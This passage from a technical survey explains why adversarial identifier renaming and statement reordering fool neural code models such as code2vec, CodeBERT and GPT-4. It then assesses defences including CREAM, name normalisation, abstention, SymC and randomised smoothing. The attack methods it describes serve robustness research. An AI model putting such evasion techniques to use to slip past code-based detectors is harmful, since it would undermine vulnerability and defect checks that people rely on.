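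The second model would probably learn something, since the names that Yefet and colleagues chose by simple counting sometimes fooled code2vec more often than the names DAMP chose. But success would be less surprising than it was for images, because variable names are well known to carry information about a method.

An odd name such as `ttypes` is a non-robust feature if it is common in methods called `contains`, both in the training data and outside it. If the link exists only in the training data, it is an accident of that data. If there is no link at all, the model's response to the name is a bug in that one network. Counting how often the name appears in `contains` methods, in the training data and in newer code, would help to tell these cases apart.

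If the cause lies in the data, models with different architectures should share weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues found signs of this in images. When they trained five architectures on the mislabelled images, the original model's adversarial images most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the training. The evidence from code is mixed. Suneja and colleagues' three vulnerability detectors tended to flag the same functions in artificial data, but even the most transferable adversarial programs in Wen and colleagues' benchmark fooled a second model only about a third of the time. The theory also doesn't explain why GGNN was harder to fool than code2vec on the same data, unless the architecture affects which features a model learns.

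The theory predicts that training can teach a model to resist a change if enough robust evidence remains. This fits the results for PLBART, which recovered completely from renamed functions in translation but only partly in summarisation, where the name is a strong clue. It also fits Risse and Böhme's finding that training on one change rarely helped with another, because different changes may alter different features.

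### Accidents of the training data

A pattern can also hold in the training data purely by chance. Imagine 10,000 rare names that have nothing to do with vulnerabilities, each appearing in five training functions. If half of all functions are vulnerable, the chance that a name's five functions all have the same label is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

so about 625 of the names will look like perfect clues. If each name appeared in 20 functions, the expected number would be 0.02.

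Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues argue in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) that such accidents are a major cause of adversarial examples wherever inputs consist of separate symbols. They tested text, DNA and graphs, but not code. In one test, they replaced about 10% of the words in restaurant and shop reviews with words of similar meaning and had models classify the reviews as positive or negative.

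| Model | Original | Random replacements | Chosen replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 88.0% | 86.8% | 44.5% |
| LSTM | 94.7% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| Word-level convolutional network | 94.2% | 94.7% | 34.5% |
| Character-level convolutional network | 94.9% | 93.1% | 49.8% |

Naive Bayes adds up the log-odds of individual words, much like the classifier in the name-and-structure example, so this kind of weakness doesn't require a deep network.

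Two of their other results are hard to explain by accidents alone. If the accidents were in the shared training data, the same replacements should fool every model, but the word-level network still correctly classified 85.2% of the reviews written to fool the LSTM. Chosen changes to DNA sequences also cut an LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%, though DNA has only four letters and the model had 100,000 training examples. A large vocabulary can't explain that result, unless longer stretches of DNA function as words.

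Memorisation is a closely related explanation. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) cites a 2017 study in which networks that memorised more were also more vulnerable. If memorisation is the cause, models with many weights and little data should be the easiest to fool. Code2vec fits this prediction, since it is far larger than the two graph models and was much easier to fool. But GNN-FiLM was harder to fool than GGNN, despite being larger.

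Accidental links should also be easy to break by training on randomly renamed programs, since a name that appears in all kinds of programs no longer predicts anything. They should be strongest for rare names, but in Springer and colleagues' attacks on code2seq, frequent words did more damage than words drawn from the whole vocabulary.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an earlier explanation, which concerns the way networks compute rather than the data. Take a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by

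$$\varepsilon \, m \, n$$

where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* is the average size of a weight. With 1,000 pixels, weights of 0.1 and shifts of 0.01, the total changes by 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change it by about 0.03. The gap widens as images get larger.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are close enough to linear for this to work on them too. They shifted every pixel according to the sign of the gradient and fooled one network on 89.4% of handwritten digits. After adversarial training, a larger network of the same type failed on 17.9%. Training on two kinds of random noise hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

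Code can't be changed through many tiny shifts the way an image can, and a single change to a program is far more disruptive than a slight shift of one pixel, as *Adversarial Robustness for Code* notes. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) points out that a gradient-guided search on text may also end at a point that doesn't correspond to real text.

Part of the argument still applies to code, because the gain formula that DAMP uses to rank names is also a linear approximation. The size of the vocabulary matters here in the way the number of pixels does for images. If the gains from random names followed a bell curve centred on zero, the best of 10,000 names would lie about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. A chosen name could then do great harm even if most names did little.

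The graph models in Yefet and colleagues' experiment roughly fit this pattern, since random names rarely fooled GGNN but chosen ones often did. Code2vec did not, because random names alone changed most of its correct predictions. The very uneven loss that Srikant and colleagues found in a seq2seq model also suggests that the model was far from linear, even over short distances.

If linearity were the main cause, models that are closer to linear should be easier to fool. Code2vec, which represents a method by a weighted average of path vectors, fits this prediction, but it differs from the graph models in too many other ways for the comparison to be a good test. The theory also predicts that models learn more from names chosen to fool them than from random ones. Consistent with this, Srikant and colleagues' models became more robust when trained against a stronger attack.

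### Compressing the input

A classifier usually reduces its input to a few numbers before assigning a label. A digit classifier, for instance, might turn 784 pixels into ten scores. *Trust but Verify* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2019) argues that this compression makes a classifier fragile even if its design is otherwise optimal.

In the simplest case, the decision depends on only 10 of 784 independent directions. Random noise spreads evenly across all 784, so only 10/784 of its squared length falls in the directions that matter, while an attacker can put the whole change in those 10. The noise therefore has to be about √78.4 ≈ 9 times as long as the attacker's change to have the same effect. This would explain how a classifier can cope with heavy noise and still fail on a small, well-chosen change.

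Yi and colleagues tested their ideas on speech and handwritten digits, and their argument depends on the length of a change, which has no obvious meaning for programs. Compression can also protect a model, since one that discarded every name before making a prediction would be immune to renaming. Vulnerability therefore depends on what a model keeps, and the theory doesn't predict that for code.

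The theory also does little to explain why some architectures are more easily fooled than others, because they all compress their input. Code2vec compresses a whole method into one vector, while code2seq goes back to the paths for each word of its output, so we might expect code2vec to be more fragile. In Rabin and colleagues' tests it was, but only slightly. The theory doesn't predict which adversarial programs are easily learned either, except that training must change what information the model keeps.

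### Unfamiliar names

Strange names may fool models simply because nothing like them appeared in training. Du and colleagues suggest that this difference between training inputs and later ones, called a distribution shift, explains some of the success of renaming attacks. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes defences built on the same idea, which detect and remove changes that don't look like ordinary code.

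Unfamiliarity does not seem to be the main cause, because the strangest names do not consistently do the most damage. In Wen and colleagues' benchmark, random strings succeeded only slightly more often than names close to the original, and much less often on clone detection. Ordinary names can also mislead models. Renaming `total` to `answer` misled code2seq, and CODA takes its replacement names from real programs.

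If putting a familiar name like `answer` in an unfamiliar place counts as a distribution shift, then nearly every adversarial program involves one, and the theory no longer predicts which programs will fool the model.

Random strings often fooled CodeT5, even though its pre-training on a large body of code should have helped by leaving fewer names unfamiliar. Models should also learn strange names easily once they have seen enough of them, but after Zhang and colleagues retrained two models on renamed programs, a new search for names that would fool them still succeeded about half the time. The 2,000 renamed programs may have been too few.

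The idea looks more promising for some large language models, such as GPT-5.2, which lost nearly as much accuracy when only a function's input changed.

### Names as a misleading cause

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Gao, Gao et al., 2022) gives an example in which a model called NCS correctly predicted the name `sort` for a function. When the variable `arr` was renamed to `f`, the model predicted `open` instead. Functions that open files often use `f` for the file, so the model had probably learned to associate `f` with `open`.

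In statistics, a confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlated although neither causes the other. Here the confounder is the programmer's purpose, which influences both the variable names and the function's name. Changing a variable's name doesn't change what the function is for. When an attacker picks variable names without regard to that purpose, the correlation breaks.

People sometimes describe the names themselves as the confounder. In the graph that Gao and colleagues draw, however, they are one of two inputs to the model:

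```
other code ─────────────────────► prediction
other code + names ─► combined ─► prediction
names ──────────────────────────► prediction
```

Gao and colleagues treat the first two routes as helpful and the third as misleading. Their method, CREAM, estimates what the model would predict if it received only the names, then reduces the influence of that prediction. The prediction is counterfactual because the model never receives the names alone.

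CREAM runs the same network on the code without its names, on the full code and on the names alone. During training, the network learns to answer correctly from the first and last of these inputs and from the average of all three. To make a prediction, CREAM adds up the three sets of scores but gives less weight to the last:

$$Z = Z_{\text{no names}} + Z_{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha)\, Z_{\text{names}}$$

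The value of *α* lies between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the dataset. With some invented scores, the correction works like this.

| | `sort` | `open` |
|---|---|---|
| Code without names | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Full code | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Names alone | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Total with *α* = 0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Total with *α* = 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Even with *α* = 1, names still affect the result through the full code. If each run produced ideal log-odds in the name-and-structure example, the total would be 2.77*s* + 2.94*n*, and the answer would still follow the name every time. CREAM could change an answer only if the structure clue were right more than 81.3% of the time, instead of 80%.

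### Does the correction work?

Gao and colleagues tested CREAM on programs whose identifiers they had all replaced with random ones from the same dataset. The table gives F1 for function naming, averaged over six languages, and accuracy for the other tasks. The last column is the share of lost performance that CREAM restored.

| Task and model | Original | Original, with CREAM | Renamed | Renamed, with CREAM | Restored |
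|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function naming, CodeBERT | 40.8 | 40.5 | 17.9 | 26.1 | 36% |
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 63.5 | 64.1 | 57.2 | 62.0 | 77% |
| Problem classification, CodeBERT | 98.0 | 98.3 | 95.8 | 97.6 | 82% |
| Problem classification, ASTNN | 98.0 | 98.2 | 89.4 | 96.1 | 77% |
| Problem classification, TBCNN | 96.8 | 97.0 | 68.5 | 83.1 | 52% |

CREAM also reduced ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT from 54% to 25% on defect detection and from 46% to 21% on problem classification. It helped sequence, tree and graph models, as one would expect if all three learn the same misleading link between names and labels.

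However, CodeBERT kept most of its gain on renamed programs when Gao and colleagues turned off the counterfactual step by setting *α* to zero. It kept 63% of the gain in naming PHP functions, 85% in defect detection and 79% in problem classification. Training on code without names seems to matter more. When they left it out, accuracy on renamed programs in problem classification fell to 89.9%, well below CodeBERT's score without CREAM.

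Much of CREAM may therefore amount to data augmentation plus an average of several predictions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler way of combining predictions might do as well, but they didn't compare CREAM with one. The results show that relying less on names makes these models more robust, which the theory of non-robust features also predicts.

They also report larger gains on smaller datasets and suggest that models overfit more on them, which would support the memorisation account. The pattern holds for NCS, whose F1 on renamed programs more than doubled in JavaScript and rose by 84% in Ruby. But the other two models gained least on Ruby, which has the least training data of the six languages.

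### When the name is part of the answer

The causal account works best when names have no bearing on the right answer, which isn't always the case. These two Python functions are identical except for their names:

```python
def cost(price, quantity):
    return price * quantity

def area(width, height):
    return width * height
```

When two functions with different names differ otherwise only in their variable names, a model that has to name each one from its body and parameters can tell them apart only by those variable names. A model that gave the same answer for both would resist any renaming of variables but be wrong about at least one function. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, replacing all variable names with placeholders lowered F1 for function naming by 13% in Java and 30% in Python.

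Vulnerability detection is different, because renaming a variable can't add or remove a bug. A name such as `unchecked_length` may be a useful hint when the code is hard to analyse, but a perfect detector wouldn't need it. If this difference matters, reliance on names should be easier to train out in tasks where the label depends only on what the program does. CREAM restored about 80% of CodeBERT's losses in defect detection and problem classification, but only 36% in function naming. The comparison is rough, because the tasks use different measures and renaming reduced performance far more in function naming.

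## Can resistance to equivalent programs be built in or proved?

Adversarial training makes errors rarer, but some rewrite that nobody has tried may still fool the model. A more ambitious goal is a model that is built or proved to give the same answer for every equivalent version of a program. No useful model, neural or not, can do this for all rewrites.

### Why full invariance is impossible

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, implies that any classifier that always halts and gives equivalent programs the same answer must give every program the same answer. The theorem covers programs in a general-purpose language, with no limit on their length or memory.

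To see why, suppose a classifier *C* meets both conditions but doesn't always give the same answer. Let `loop` be a program that runs forever on every input. Some program `a` must get a different answer from `loop`. Now take any program `p` and any input `i`, and write a new program:

```python
def q(x):
    p(i)          # ignore the result and hide any output or error
    return a(x)
```

If `p` halts on `i`, then `q` does exactly what `a` does, so *C* must give it the same answer as `a`. If `p` never halts on `i`, then `q` runs forever on every input, so *C* must give it the same answer as `loop`. Running *C* on `q` would therefore reveal whether `p` halts on `i`. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so *C* can't exist.

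The same limit applies to conventional analysis tools. As *Adversarial Robustness for Code* notes, predicting a property of a program is usually undecidable, so these tools approximate the ideal answer.

Allowing the classifier to answer "don't know" doesn't help if all equivalent programs must still get the same answer, because "don't know" counts as just another answer in the proof. But a classifier can be right on some versions of a program and abstain on others. For instance, a tool could run a program for a thousand steps on a fixed input, report a crash if one occurs, and otherwise abstain. It would never give equivalent programs contradictory answers, though it might abstain on a slower version of a program whose crash it had reported.

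### Why the theorem doesn't explain `ttypes`

You can easily check whether two programs differ only in their variable names by numbering the variables in order of appearance and comparing the results. A classifier can therefore ignore renaming and still be useful, so Rice's theorem doesn't explain why renaming a variable fools code2vec.

Real models also accept only programs of limited length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 512 positions, there are about 10²⁴⁰⁶ possible inputs. Because this number is finite, a table listing the right answer for each input would be a perfectly invariant classifier. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a table, but the table would be too large to build.

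### How hard is it to find the worst rewrite?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved that even finding an imperfect model's worst failures is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the solution takes an enormous amount of time.

The proof starts from a problem about finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one letter at a time and accept or reject it. The problem is to decide, given several automata, whether there is a string that all of them accept, and it is known to be PSPACE-hard.

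They turn it into an attack by writing a program with one variable for each automaton's current state. The attacker's transformation takes a letter and updates every variable to its automaton's next state, so a sequence of transformations corresponds to a string. The loss is 1 if all the automata are in accepting states and 0 otherwise, so the attacker can reach a loss of 1 only if there is a string that all the automata accept.

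For example, suppose one automaton accepts strings whose length is a multiple of 3, and another accepts strings whose length leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The program starts with `v1 = 0` and `v2 = 0`, then uses `v1` to count the letters modulo 3 and `v2` to count them modulo 4.

| Transformations applied | `v1` | `v2` | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
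| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The loss stays at 0 for the first eight steps, so the attacker can't use it to tell that they are getting close. The proof allows for sequences of up to *n*ᵐ steps, where *m* is the number of automata and *n* is the number of states in the largest. For ten automata with ten states each, the limit is ten billion steps.

The proof uses a specially designed transformation and loss, so it doesn't show that the eight transformations in the experiments are hard to search. The proof's transformation also changes variables' values, which preserves the program's behaviour only if nothing reads them.

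Exhaustive testing is practical only when the number of changes is small. With eight transformations and 15,000 possible words, a tester has at most 120,000 ways to make one change at a given place, and could try them all on a few programs. Five such changes give up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ combinations, so the tester has to sample. Developers can rule out failures from a chosen kind of change without searching by designing the model so that the change has no effect.

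### Normalising names

The simplest design replaces every variable name with a standard one before the model reads the program. These two Python functions do the same thing:

```python
def f(values):
    total = 0
    for value in values:
        total += value
    return total
```

```python
def f(ttypes):
    answer = 0
    for q in ttypes:
        answer += q
    return answer
```

If we number the variables in order of appearance, both become:

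```python
def f(v1):
    v2 = 0
    for v3 in v1:
        v2 += v3
    return v2
```

The model now receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer whatever its weights are. This makes it immune to variable renaming without any special training. However, the normaliser has to leave some names alone, such as those of library functions, and an attacker may be able to exploit these.

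Numbering can also make other changes more disruptive. If an attacker adds an unused variable at the top of the function, every existing variable gets a new name, with `v1` becoming `v2`, `v2` becoming `v3`, and so on.

Normalising also discards any useful information in the names. Gonçalves measured the effect on LLaMA 3.2, used as a vulnerability detector and fine-tuned on adversarial programs. Normalising both variable and function names lowered its F1 on transformed programs from 65% to 63% and its accuracy from 65% to 64%. The test set had only about 1,000 functions, so differences this small could be due to chance.

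The loss in performance could be larger for other models, because this one had already been fine-tuned to work with normalised names in an earlier round. It also depends on the task, and Gao and colleagues measured much larger losses in function naming.

### Removing what the model doesn't need

Parts of a program other than names may also be irrelevant to the answer. Bielik and Vechev combined three methods to make models ignore irrelevant parts, or give no answer when their confidence is low. The models predicted the types of variables and expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript.

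The first method, abstention, gives the model "abstain" as an extra answer. The model's confidence is 1 minus the probability it gives to abstaining, and it answers only if its confidence reaches a chosen threshold. Bielik and Vechev argue that learning when to abstain is easier for a model than learning the right answer in every case.

The second is adversarial training, with 20 modified versions of each example in every pass through the data.

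The third removes edges from the program graph. It uses gradients to estimate how much each node affects the prediction, then keeps the fewest edges that still connect the important nodes to the place where the model predicts a type. For example, a call to `parseInt` returns a number whatever its arguments are, so the model can ignore them when predicting the type of the result.

A node with no remaining route to the prediction can't affect it. Which edges are kept depends only on the type of edge and the grammatical types of the two nodes it connects. If the choice also depended on names, an attacker could change the graph by renaming a variable.

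Bielik and Vechev train several models in sequence. Each model adds the types it predicts with high confidence to the program, and the next model uses them as input. Once one model has predicted that `parseInt` returns a number, the next can infer the type of `v` in `v = parseInt(...)`.

The table shows results for GGNN and for GNT, a transformer adapted to graphs. Robustness is the share of cases in which no attempted modification caused a wrong answer.

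| Training | GGNN accuracy | GGNN robustness | GNT accuracy | GNT robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 52.1% | 89.3% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial training only | 86.1% | 57.9% | 88.3% | 50.0% |
| Full method, always answering | 87.7% | 67.0% | 86.6% | 62.3% |
| Full method, allowed to abstain | 99.80% | 99.01% | 99.93% | 99.98% |

When a model always answers, a case counts as robust only if the model is also right on the original program, so we can convert these figures into attack success rates. For GGNN after ordinary training, the rate is (86.7 − 52.1) / 86.7, or about 40%. It falls to 33% with adversarial training alone and 24% with the full method.

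The figures in the last row are inflated because abstaining counts as robust, and both models abstained about 70% of the time. A model that never answered would score 100%. GNT answered 29.3% of the original cases correctly, and in 90% of those it kept the right answer under every modification. So it was consistently right in about 26% of all cases, compared with 67% for GGNN when GGNN had to answer every time.

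Abstaining may still be the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. But an attacker may only want to stop the model from answering, and some modification made GNT abstain in 10% of the cases it had originally answered correctly, compared with 24% for GGNN.

Bielik and Vechev don't report results for edge removal alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from it. Their results come from trying 1,300 modifications per case, which doesn't prove robustness. They suggest that, when very few nodes still matter, a tester could check every allowed renaming of those nodes, which would prove robustness to renaming for the case being tested.

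### Treating reordered statements as a symmetry

Pei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, designed a transformer called SymC that gives the same answer when certain statements change places. Consider this program:

```python
x = 2          # line 1
y = 4          # line 2
z = x + y      # line 3
print(z)       # line 4
```

Lines 1 and 2 can change places without affecting the result, but lines 3 and 4 can't. A program dependence graph records these constraints. It has an edge from one statement to another if the second uses a value that the first sets, or if swapping them could otherwise change what the program does. Here the edges are 1 → 3, 2 → 3 and 3 → 4.

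An automorphism rearranges a graph's nodes without changing its connections. Swapping nodes 1 and 2 exchanges the edges 1 → 3 and 2 → 3, so the graph stays the same. Swapping nodes 3 and 4 would turn 3 → 4 into 4 → 3, which isn't an edge. The only automorphisms of this graph are the swap of 1 and 2 and the arrangement that leaves every node in place.

The automorphisms of a graph form a group, so combining any two of them, or undoing any one, gives another automorphism. A model that respects each automorphism therefore also respects any sequence of them.

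SymC does this in two steps. The first, *r*, turns each statement into a vector. If a member *g* of the group reorders the statements, it reorders the vectors in the same way but doesn't change their contents. This property is called equivariance:

$$r(g(x)) = g(r(x))$$

The second step, *p*, makes a prediction that doesn't depend on the order of the vectors, for instance by averaging them. Together they give

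$$p(r(g(x))) = p(g(r(x))) = p(r(x))$$

so the answer stays the same.

In an ordinary transformer, each token's vector depends partly on its position in the text, so moving a statement changes the vectors of its tokens. If we simply removed the position information, the model would treat every order of the statements the same. It couldn't distinguish `x = 1; x = 2` from `x = 2; x = 1`, which leave `x` with different values.

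SymC instead adds a number from the dependence graph to each attention score. If *Q* and *K* are the usual query and key vectors, which determine how much attention one statement pays to another, the weights are

$$\text{softmax}(QK^{T} + d)$$

where *d* describes how the statements are connected. In the four-line example, lines 1 and 2 have the same relationship to line 3, so *d* has the same value for both. Swapping them moves their attention weights without changing the values. In `x = 1; x = 2`, the graph has an edge between the two assignments, so the model can still tell which comes first.

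Pei and colleagues prove that the automorphisms of an exact graph of a program's execution preserve the program's behaviour, and that SymC's attention is equivariant to these automorphisms. The equivariance holds for any weights, so it doesn't depend on training. But building the exact graph would require listing every possible path through the program, so SymC uses the dependence graph, which may contain extra edges.

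This can lose automorphisms, although Pei and colleagues claim that it doesn't. Suppose a cautious analysis of the four-line example added an edge from line 1 to line 2 because it couldn't rule out a connection. Swapping the two lines would reverse that edge, so the swap would no longer be an automorphism.

Some harmless reorderings aren't automorphisms even when the graph is exact. For example, the second and third statements of `a = 1; b = a + 1; c = 5; print(b + c)` can change places, but only the second depends on `a`, so swapping their nodes would change the graph. The theorem doesn't cover this reordering, although SymC may handle it correctly in practice.

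They also measured how often reordering statements changed the function name that a model predicted.

| Model | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| SymC | 0% |
| GGNN | 7% |
| WizardCoder | 14% |
| CodeT5 | 16% |
| CodeLlama | 18% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 31% |
| DOBF | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| code2seq | 52% |
| code2vec | 61% |

SymC's score follows from its design, so the other models' results are more informative. GGNN was much more stable than code2vec and code2seq, as in Rabin and colleagues' tests, though nothing in its design guarantees this. Larger models weren't consistently more stable, since GPT-4's answers changed more often than those of the smaller CodeT5. None of these models is current, so the figures may not apply to today's systems.

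Pei and colleagues tested SymC on five tasks and report that, without any pre-training, it beat extensively pre-trained models by up to 67.5%. On source-code rewrites other than reordering, none of which it had seen in training, it beat the best existing models by up to 30.8%, despite being about 105 times smaller. These are the largest gains, so they don't show how much SymC helps on a typical task.

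The guarantee doesn't cover renaming, and numbering the variables in order of appearance before running SymC could break it. `x = 2; y = 4` would become `v1 = 2; v2 = 4`, while `y = 4; x = 2` would become `v1 = 4; v2 = 2`. These contain different statements, so SymC's outputs could differ. Calling every variable `VAR` and using the graph to record which uses refer to the same variable might solve this.

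### Voting over scrambled copies

In March 2026, Han, Song and colleagues introduced ENBECOME in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding*. The method can be applied to an existing model using only its predictions. It uses randomised smoothing, which replaces a single prediction with a vote among the model's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the input. They believe it is the first method to provide certified robustness for code models.

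ENBECOME makes 100 copies of a program. In each copy, it picks about 90% of the identifiers at random and scrambles them by inserting, replacing or deleting characters. It changes every occurrence of a name in the same way, so the program should still work. The model classifies all the copies, and ENBECOME uses the most common answer. An attacker's carefully chosen name usually stops fooling the model after a few random edits, so the model should still classify most of the copies correctly.

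The certificate is a claim about how many names an attacker could change without changing the result of the vote. Suppose a program has *h* names, each copy leaves *k* of them intact, and the attacker has changed *r*. If all *r* are among the scrambled names, the change should make no difference to that copy. The chance that at least one of them remains intact is

$$\beta = 1 - \binom{h-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

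A sample of 100 votes gives only an estimate of how often the model would choose the right answer over all possible copies. ENBECOME therefore calculates a lower limit *p*₋ and an upper limit *p*₊ for that share. According to Han and colleagues, the attack can't change the result, with 99.9% confidence, if

$$p_- - \beta\,p_+ > 0.5$$

For example, suppose a program has seven names, each copy leaves one intact, and the model gives the right answer for all 100 copies. The lower limit is then 0.001^(1/100) ≈ 0.933, and the upper limit is almost 1. With *k* = 1, *β* is *r*/7.

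| Names changed by the attacker | *β* | Guaranteed share of right votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.790 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.648 |
| 3 | 0.429 | 0.505 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 0.362 |

The right answer keeps its majority if the attacker changes up to three names, so the certified radius is 3. Using 1,000 copies would raise the lower limit to 0.993, but the radius would still be 3. Leaving two names intact instead of one would reduce the radius to 1. Scrambling more names therefore gives a stronger guarantee, but it leaves the model with less information.

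For CodeBERT, the average radius was 1.63 names in defect detection, where programs had 6.55 names on average, and 2.39 names in clone detection, where they had 8.20. An attacker who can rename every variable can therefore usually change many more names than the guarantee covers.

Two steps in the proof are doubtful. The proof assumes that scrambling completely hides a name, but `array` might become `arrQy` while `ttypes` becomes `ttQpes`, and the model could still tell them apart. Replacing each chosen name with a fixed placeholder would fix this. The proof also multiplies two probabilities as if they were independent, although the model's answer may depend on which names remain intact. Using *β* instead of *βp*₊ would avoid this problem and hardly change the example above. Until someone fixes both steps, the reported radii are better treated as estimates than as guarantees.

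ENBECOME also did well in tests against actual attacks, whose success rates on CodeBERT appear below.

| Task and attack | Without ENBECOME | With ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, MHM | 36.1% | 8.8% |
| Defect detection, ALERT | 46.8% | 8.7% |
| Defect detection, CODA | 44.4% | 11.7% |
| Clone detection, MHM | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| Clone detection, ALERT | 17.7% | 1.4% |
| Clone detection, CODA | 38.1% | 1.7% |

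Accuracy on ordinary programs rose slightly in defect detection, from 61.86% to 62.15%, and stayed at 96.72% in clone detection. The main drawback is speed, because the model has to run 100 times to classify one program. This took 0.7 seconds in defect detection and 1.5 seconds in clone detection, compared with under 0.02 seconds for models protected by retraining.

ENBECOME also reduced ALERT's success rate in defect detection from 79% to 25% on GraphCodeBERT and from 69% to 29% on CodeLlama. However, CodeLlama answered only 48% of the yes-or-no questions correctly before the attack, so its result is weak evidence about robustness. It's also unclear whether the attackers searched for names that would fool the vote or reused programs designed to fool the unprotected model, which would be a much easier test to pass.

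The certificate doesn't cover inserted code, reordered statements or rewritten loops. CODA both restructures programs and renames identifiers, and ENBECOME greatly reduced CODA's success rate. But renaming is the more damaging part of that attack, so ENBECOME may mostly be blocking the new names. Extending the vote to inserted code might require deleting random statements from each copy, which could remove the bug the model is supposed to find.
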